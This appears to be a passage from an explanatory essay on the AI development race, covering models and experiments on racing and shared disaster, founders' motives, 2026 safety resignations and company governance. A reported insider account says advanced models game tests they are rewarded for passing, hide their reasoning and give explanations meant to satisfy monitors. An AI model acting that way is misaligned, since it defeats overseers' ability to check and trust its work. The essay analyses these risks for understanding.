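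Research can help more, because rivals can adopt it. If safety research everywhere became 25% more productive, Gan's three companies would face a 63% risk at their old speed. They would respond by going faster, which would raise the risk to 66% and leave about three-quarters of the benefit. To offset the 22 percentage points of risk it added by joining, a third company would have to make everyone's safety research one and a half to two times as productive, which would be difficult for one company but is not obviously impossible.

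Some safety research also makes models more profitable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Anthropic notes that people still argue over whether it was really safety work, because it also made models commercially useful. Anthropic thinks it was, partly because later safety methods built on it.

The research strategy works best if making AI safe is difficult but achievable. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic plans to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. But Anthropic also warns that signs of this may be sudden and hard to spot, so a company at the frontier might recognize the problem only after helping to build the systems it should have warned about.

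A careful company could matter most by influencing law, because in Gan's model the risk falls sharply only under a rule that binds every company. Devoting more computing to safety does much less on its own. If each company had to use 25% of its computing for safety, those racing would use the rest for capabilities, and the risk would still be 54%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which includes audits but no speed limit, will not slow the race.

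A third company would make up for its 22 points if its presence raised the chance of a full common rule by about 32 percentage points, assuming there would be no rule without it. For the more realistic rule, which adds at most 12 months, it would need to raise the chance by almost 80 points. A fourth company would need to raise the chance of the full rule by only about 8 points.

When a leading developer tells lawmakers that a limit is workable and that it would accept one, they will find this harder to dismiss than the same advice from a critic outside the industry. But the developer also has revenue to protect and may prefer rules that suit its own products. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that companies may support common limits out of self-interest, because such limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A careful company could therefore sincerely support a binding rule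 even if its motives were entirely commercial, and its less careful rivals have the same reason to support it.

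## Experiments on racing and on shared disaster

The companies in Gan's model calculate their best speed exactly. Real people might be more frightened or more eager to win, and researchers can study this by paying volunteers to play simplified races. In a separate group of experiments, all the players lose money unless enough of them give some up.

### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played a company racing against one other company, in a game based on Han and colleagues' model of safe and unsafe developers.

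In each round, both players choose a move at the same time. A safe move takes a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earn more points immediately, whatever the rival does. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who played unsafely half the time under the 90% maximum would face a 45% risk. The loser keeps their points, however many unsafe moves they made.

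The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules. The last column shows how participants played from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against an always-safe rival | Share of moves that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
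| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 90%, always making the unsafe move is disastrous for both players. But a player who makes a single unsafe move against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize, at a risk of only 10%. Because one unsafe move can decide the race, participants had a strong reason to make at least a few.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one. They also expected that people's appetite for risk, measured by which of six gambles they chose, would predict how often they played unsafely. The results supported neither hypothesis.

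They added the 10% version later, and people played unsafely more often in it. Participants therefore paid some attention to the danger, but raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no difference. This somewhat weakens the argument from self-preservation, which depends on people becoming more careful as the danger to themselves grows.

### What came before an unsafe move

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they chose what to test after seeing how people had behaved. Researchers who check enough patterns will find some that are due to chance, so exploratory results need a new experiment to confirm them.

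Their fullest analysis estimates how several factors changed the odds of an unsafe move. A positive coefficient means higher odds. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| | Coefficient | *p*-value | Change in the odds of an unsafe move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 | 0.002 | 83% higher |
| Being one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.048 | 26% lower |
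| Own first move was unsafe | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 | 24% higher |

A player who would otherwise choose the unsafe move half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after the rival had played unsafely, and about 57% of the time when one step behind.

The effect of falling behind gives the paper its title, but the evidence for it is weak. The estimate in the table applies only when both players' last moves were safe. If a participant's own last move was unsafe, being further ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The effect also loses statistical significance when the analysis excludes participants' first moves.

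The evidence that people copy their rivals is stronger, but it also narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057) in another type of analysis, which the researchers had preregistered for a different question. Neither result proves cause and effect, because each player's moves depend on everything both players did earlier. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how safely people would have played without one.

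### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, put seven language models through the same race, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Three Google models ranged from 73% to 83%.

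Groups with similar averages can play very differently. Some people were cautious, others reckless, and many followed their rival, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of patterns. Claude Opus 5 responded far more to the danger than the human participants did, playing unsafely on almost every move when the maximum risk was lowest and on almost none when it was highest.

Pham and colleagues warn against reading these moves as strategy, because a model can give a valid answer without following the game. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changed the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. These results are poor evidence about Claude Opus 5, which is far more capable and could probably keep track of the score in a nine-round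 game.

Their other reason for caution also applies to the stronger models. They tested five of the seven models with different characters, and changing the instructions from a very cautious character to a very risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model's moves may therefore depend more on the description of its role than on the incentives in the game. In people, by contrast, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. The results are a poor guide to how the companies that built the models would behave.

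### When everyone loses together

In this race, only a winner who has taken risks can suffer a setback. One player's recklessness can deprive the other of the prize but can't destroy what the other has already earned, so the experiment tests competition but not shared catastrophe.

Other researchers have studied shared disaster, mostly with climate change in mind. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) described the original game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they lost the rest with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

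When the risk of loss is 90%, the group clearly does better if everyone contributes. Players who each give €20 keep €20 for certain, while players who all give nothing keep €4 on average. Even so, only about half of the groups facing that risk reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the game as a baseline for its own experiment. Most groups facing the lower risks missed the target, but at a 10% risk giving nothing was reasonable, since it left players with €36 on average.

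The game is a kind of stag hunt, because nobody wants to give €20 to a fund that will miss its target anyway, so talking beforehand should help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better results in later experiments when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and how they expected it to go. But players determined to contribute nothing ignored these messages.

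### Not knowing where the danger starts

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players make pledges and varied what they knew about the danger. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1, and every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost each member about €15.

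| What the groups knew | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average pledge per player | Average number bought per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 14.7 | 15.1 |
| 150 chips needed, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 15.8 | 7.7 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips needed, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 15.5 | 8.0 |

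Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not reduce cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how many chips would prevent it. They pledged slightly more under that uncertainty, yet about four in five bought fewer chips than they had pledged. When players knew the number needed, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged.

A known target gives each player a strong reason to keep their word. If everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who buys 14 saves €1 but loses €15. With a target somewhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. That is worth at most €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip earns, so the chip isn't worth paying €1 for, even though it is worth up to €2 to all ten players together. The players had the same fear of loss in both versions, but when the target was uncertain,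 most of the benefit of each chip went to other people.

AI developers face an uncertain threshold, since nobody knows how capable a misaligned system would have to be to overpower humanity. Fudenberg and Koh's companies knew exactly where the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that real companies would find it much harder to keep each other to a safe pace, and that their pledges would be a poor guide to their actions.

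In each of the two groups that failed with a known target, a single player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged, and that was enough to cause the catastrophe for all ten players.

Better measurement of the danger could help, but it may need to be very precise. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, repeated the experiment with narrower ranges. Every group still failed when the target was between 140 and 160 chips, but 40% succeeded when it was between 145 and 155. These success rates come from a summary by Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They then tested whether a warning partway through could keep a group from failing.

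Hurlstone and colleagues put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40 to contribute over ten rounds. If a group missed its target, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups learned halfway through that the target was in a narrower range than they had thought. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers counted how many groups gave at least $120, the middle of every range.

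| What the groups knew about the target | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to between $84 and $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to between $108 and $132 | $124 | 70% |

The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups in each row, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. After the precise warning, $22 from each player would have made a group completely safe, but only two groups in ten gave that much. AI companies that received a similarly precise warning might slow down, but not enough to be safe.

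### Buying your own way out

In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) gave 7,504 students in groups of four the option to protect themselves without helping anyone else. Two members of each group started with 120 units of money and two with 80. The group could protect everyone for 160 units in total, or a player could protect only themselves for 60. Anyone left without protection lost everything.

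About 61% of groups paid for the shared protection. But 47% of players, and 62% of the richer ones, bought their own protection. In most of the successful groups, at least one player had bought protection they turned out not to need. Groups ended with 86 units on average but could have kept 240.

Unlike these students, AI companies have no private way to escape a catastrophe, which should make cooperation easier for them. That advantage disappears if a company's leaders think building AGI first would protect them.

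More hopefully, groups that gave more to the shared fund in the first round were more likely to succeed, and each extra unit was associated with 11% higher odds of success. A company that slows down first might likewise encourage others to slow down, although the groups that gave more early may simply have been more cooperative throughout.

### From small sums to boards and founders

The people in these experiments played for small sums, while founders of AI companies have far more at stake. The Prolific participants could earn a bonus of at most £5, and Barrett and Dannenberg's students stood to lose about €15.

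Larger sums would not necessarily change the results, which depend on how the loss compares with the price of preventing it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's uncertain version, the catastrophe cost €15. If it had cost more than €95, a selfish player would have gained by buying an expensive chip, provided that the others had bought enough to give the group a chance. A founder who fears death far more than losing the race might be in that position. One who thinks their own company's speed barely affects the chance of catastrophe would be closer to the students.

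People who start AI companies may also be far more confident than almost anyone in these samples, and volunteers with average confidence can't show how founders would behave. Ordinary differences in character do seem to matter less than the situation. Malthouse and colleagues note that students have behaved much like more representative samples in comparable studies, and richer players tended to buy private protection in all 34 countries. In both Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment and the race, people's attitudes to risk did not predict what they did.

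Companies also make decisions differently from the participants in these experiments. A Prolific participant had two minutes to choose each move against an anonymous stranger, while a company's board can take months, ask experts, talk to its rivals and pay inspectors to check on them. The board also has to answer to investors, who may want it to go faster. These differences could make a company either more or less careful than the participants.

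The experiments therefore don't show how likely AI companies are to cooperate. But they are good evidence that a group can bring about a disaster that every member wants to avoid, even when the rules are simple and prevention is cheap. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only what players knew about the target, so they can also be confident that uncertainty about it caused cooperation to collapse.

The race to AGI combines a prize for finishing first with a risk of disaster for everyone, but none of these experiments has both. Students who bought chips gave up money, but they did not fall behind in a race. If the player who bought the fewest chips had also won a large prize, cooperation would probably have been harder, perhaps even when players knew the target.

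## What founders and staff have said about their motives

Founders of AI companies often care a great deal about who wins, unlike the players in these experiments, who had no reason to. Several founders started their companies because they feared what somebody else would do with AGI.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message.

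A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", according to the trial exhibits in The Tech Emails Files. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* adds that he wanted five people, including Musk and himself, to govern the project, and that he wanted a pay scheme designed to avoid conflicts of interest. In November he told Musk, in a message OpenAI has since published, that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

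The founders saw early on that money and danger could divert the project from its purpose. But their rule covered only what OpenAI would release, not how fast it could build, and they planned to move quickly so they could finish before Google.

Musk traces his involvement to a quarrel with Larry Page, a Google co-founder and once a close friend. Musk says he pressed Page on how humans would stay safe from AI, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for favoring humans over digital life. Musk now competes with Google, which is a reason to treat his story carefully. But physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two argue at a party, described much the same exchange in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, six years before Musk founded xAI.

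By 2016 Musk was warning that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", Tom's Hardware reports. The following year OpenAI's founders began to fear each other as well. Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit arm, and in September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to him on behalf of himself and co-founder Greg Brockman: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." Sutskever objected that Musk's terms would let Musk become the dictator instead. In the same message he told Altman that he didn't understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. If Sutskever was unsure what drove the two men after working with them for almost two years, outsiders can't learn much about their motives from their speeches.

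The founders also found that beating Google would be expensive. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," Musk wrote in an email quoted by Fortune (2024). Few donors give on that scale, so OpenAI turned to investors, who expect a return. The wish to build AGI before Google would have led the founders to create a company that needed profits even if none of them had cared about getting rich.

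### What the lawsuit settled

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared promise to run OpenAI as a nonprofit for the good of humanity. Altman replied that Musk was trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that Musk wanted OpenAI and its backer Microsoft to pay OpenAI's nonprofit foundation up to $150 billion, and wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

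On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. She said substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Musk called the ruling a technicality and promised to appeal. In July, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) described an appeal in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centers.

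The court decided the case based on dates, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a founding promise. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued that no binding promise existed and that advanced AI was too expensive to develop without commercial money. Each side's claims at trial about the other's motives are weak evidence because their companies compete for the same customers.

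The emails are better evidence, because their writers had no product to sell and did not expect the public to read them. But Altman was trying to recruit a rich man who already feared Google, so he had good reason to stress that fear. Each side also chose which messages to put forward.

### Why Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he left because he had his own view of how a company should build AI, and thought it more productive to try it elsewhere than to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He said he had not left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, or because OpenAI sold its models, which he had helped it to do.

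Dubach, a blogger who wrote a long profile of Amodei, divides the founders' case for building at the frontier into two parts. The first is that powerful AI is coming whether or not careful companies help build it, so careful companies should be among the leaders. Altman made the same argument in 2015, and the founders extended its worry about other companies to include OpenAI. The second is that a company competing on safety would push its rivals to become safer too, in a "race to the top". Only the second part gives other people a reason to welcome one more competitor, and they can check it by watching whether rivals adopt the same precautions.

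Musk gave a similar reason in 2023 for starting xAI, which he presented as a third option besides OpenAI and Google. Three of the five leading American developers therefore exist partly because their founders did not want to leave AGI to the companies already building it. The founders may all have been sincere, but together they turned a field that DeepMind led comfortably into a close race, and close races are more dangerous in most of the models described earlier.

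In a LessWrong thread started by Samin, one participant asks why anyone at Anthropic would want an extra dollar if misaligned AI would kill them too, and concludes that people there really do care about humanity's survival. The participant treats this as separate from whether Anthropic's work on capabilities makes survival more likely. The founding stories are fairly good evidence that people at Anthropic care, but hardly any evidence about the effect of their work.

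### What each motive predicts

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), by Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, was an early attempt to classify the goals of AGI projects. Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most said they wanted either to benefit humanity, the usual answer from companies, or to advance knowledge, which was more common at universities. Most had no visible involvement in AGI safety. He and two colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 and counted 72 projects.

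Baum relied on what projects published about themselves, so he could classify only the goals they were willing to state. When nearly every company says it wants to benefit humanity, the statement does not help distinguish careful companies from careless ones. A more useful question is what a company with a given motive would do if safety measures threatened its lead.

| Main motive | If rivals keep going | If every rival would slow down too |
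|---|---|---|
| Safety | Slows down, if that reduces the total danger | Slows down |
| Fear of a worse winner | Keeps going | Slows down, if it can check on the others |
| Benefit to humanity | Keeps going, if it thinks its own AGI would be better for people | Slows down, unless it thinks delay would cost more lives |
| Profit | Keeps going until danger becomes expensive | Slows down, if the danger to the company outweighs the lost growth |
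| Status | Keeps going, because people remember who was first | Slows down only if it can still be first |
| Power | Keeps going | Resists any limit that would cost it control |

Most of these motives lead a company to keep racing while its rivals do, so its speed is weak evidence of its motives. Even a company that cares only about safety will keep going if it believes others would create the same danger without it.

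A company's response to a specific, enforceable limit on all developers is better evidence of its motives than its mission statement. A founder who mainly fears that a worse developer will win should welcome a common rule with strict inspections, because it would bind the rival too. One who wants power or fame should look for reasons to refuse, or for exceptions that would keep their company ahead.

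Few people have only one motive, and founders can easily confuse a desire for profit with distrust of rivals. A founder who has a large shareholding and really distrusts rivals has two reasons to keep competing, and never has to find out which matters more. The prospect of profit may also strengthen the distrust, because believing that the other company is reckless makes it much easier to keep going with a clear conscience.

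### The resignations of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He believed that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. Nolan (2026) reports both remarks in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

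If Coxon is right, understanding the danger is not enough to slow a company down. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon claimed both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, not that it was fake. Coxon suggested that avoiding a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

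Coxon also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later under pressure. He said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. His account suggests that Anthropic's fear of a worse winner may be both sincere and exaggerated, though he had been at the company for only four months.

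Evan Hubinger, who planned the "paperclip" experiment mentioned earlier and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was making a real effort but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

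Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, although they seem to agree about the danger. Their jobs may explain part of the difference. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he stopped adding to a risk he thought unacceptable. Hubinger looks for ways to make models safe, so if he left he would give up a chance to reduce the risk. His colleague Samuel Marks cites that chance as his reason for working at Anthropic. But the company needs both kinds of employee if it is to stay at the frontier, and its safety research may make it easier for those who work on capabilities to remain there.

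Marks, writing in a personal capacity, says developers continue despite the danger because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing less responsible developers. He does not say which matters more.

Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before publishing *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that many of his former colleagues feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He was joining the independent evaluator METR because he doubted that governments would limit AI while nobody outside the companies could see the most advanced models.

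Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, saying that its safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". Two leading members of an OpenAI safety team had quit in 2024, accusing the company of putting financial gain first, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).

### A chief scientist's case for staying in front

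Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed the company's motives in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He recalled that OpenAI had sought far more computing power than it first planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence how AGI affects the world. He gave almost the same reason for its current focus on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors.

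He also wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. The strongest argument he saw for building smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other dangerous AI.

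These positions are consistent if Pachocki thinks the companies are in a stag hunt, where each should slow down only if the others do. But OpenAI still has a strong reason not to go first, because it wants to lead so that it can influence the outcome, and it could lose its lead by pausing alone for long. Keeping his promise to hold back alone would therefore set OpenAI back more than anything else in the essay, and OpenAI itself would judge when holding back is necessary.

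OpenAI's other announcements suggested that it was moving quickly. On the day the essay appeared, the company reported that its research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Nolan adds that the company had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

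### A warning from inside

Other employees have spoken to reporters only anonymously. On November 24, 2026, Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. The sources worried mainly that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to game them, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning and sometimes give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* also gives the companies' replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

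Several of these employees feared that their executives would choose profit over safety and had become "out of touch" with the danger, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Marks had said almost the opposite in September: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He may have meant senior researchers rather than executives. Executives may also be just as frightened but give more weight to staying ahead, which would look like complacency to the people below them. If so, the employees have misjudged how worried their executives are but are still right that those executives would choose profit over safety.

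The report is good evidence that serious doubts exist at both companies, but it doesn't show how common they are. Two dozen people are a small part of the workforce, and those who agree to talk to a reporter are probably more worried than most.

### Marketing, fear and who gets to speak

Axios noted in September that critics say the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful and to attract regulation that would favor them. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so the suspicion is reasonable, but it fits executives better than researchers. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, although he still owns part of OpenAI. Benton points out that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. Warnings also don't reliably help a company's valuation.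 Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the morning of the November report, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, though other news may have contributed.

A more serious weakness is that these witnesses are a selected group. People who resign over safety are more worried than the average employee, and those who remain have either accepted the reasons for continuing or found other reasons to stay. Fear of losing influence can also keep worried employees quiet. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed more than 200 experts, including staff at four leading developers, for a report commissioned by the US State Department. Many of those who privately shared concerns expected that speaking out would end their influence over later decisions, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an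 Afterthought*.

Founders are selected even more strongly. People who feared AGI in 2015 and concluded that nobody should build it did not start AI companies. The founders either feared it and decided to build it themselves, or were not very afraid. Their sincerity is therefore not evidence that fear of catastrophe usually makes people cautious.

Surveys reach people with less at stake in any one company. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about this happening through loss of control of AI. A disaster with one specific cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause, so the numbers are best read as rough expressions of concern. They still show that serious worry was common in the field before ChatGPT made AI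 companies rich. The survey did not ask what researchers would give up to prevent a disaster.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Marks, who signed it, says that many staff "desperately want to slow down". The letter is the closest thing to a poll of the companies' staff, but because people chose whether to sign, it gives a minimum number of worried employees rather than a percentage. Most of the signers can influence how fast their company trains its next model only by threatening to leave.

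## Promises meant to withstand competition, and what became of them

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards than their employees' willingness to quit. They expected profit and rivalry to tempt their companies into taking risks, so they tried to limit their own freedom in advance. They gave other people power over the chief executive, published conditions under which they would stop, and promised resources to safety work. Because such promises are easy to make, they are little evidence of how a company will behave until keeping them becomes difficult.

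### DeepMind inside Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control something as powerful as AGI.

DeepMind was asking for independence from Google, which funded it. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to the plan. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, to speed up its AI work.

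The head of Google DeepMind now answers to Google's chief executive, who answers to the board of the parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of its shareholder votes. Any of these people could stop a dangerous project, but none has a special duty to put safety ahead of profit.

### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's founders gave a nonprofit formal control of the company. When they created a for-profit arm in 2019, they capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to humanity and could dismiss the chief executive.

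On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

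The evidence is mixed on whether this was a safety board losing to commercial interests, as people often describe it. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever their reasons, the directors had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out, because the staff and a rich partner were able to rebuild the company without the board. A board that dismissed a chief executive for going too fast would face the same problem.

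OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but it still removed the profit cap, which had worked much like the windfall clause described earlier. Altman explained that a cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors.

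Under the structure that OpenAI completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and appoints its directors. On safety questions, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholder returns. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release even if Altman supports it. In principle, this is a stronger check than the one that failed in 2023, because it lets the directors block one decision without removing a popular leader.

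### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to act through the directors it chose.

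In the months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Trust's directors did not hold a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, describes the board as it stood in October. The Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four had been empty since May. The Trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors. Shareholders had chosen the other three, who included Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Amodei breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. So for at least five months, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted him on an ordinary question such as whether to release a model. The Trust could have changed this at any time by filling the empty seat.

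The public offering gave the founders another source of power. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each remaining founder has one vote on how to use them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. These votes do not elect the Trust's directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust a good body for governance but not for AI safety. So the arrangement protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors better than it protects the public from a mistake that the founders and staff make together.

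Outside investors are now a much larger presence at Anthropic. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest initial public offering ever. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worries that being a public company will increase the pressure on Anthropic to keep its lead, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

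| Company | Who can overrule the chief executive on safety | Publicly known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's chief executive and Alphabet's board | None |
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board and its safety committee | None, unless the 2023 dismissal counts |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the Trust elects | None |

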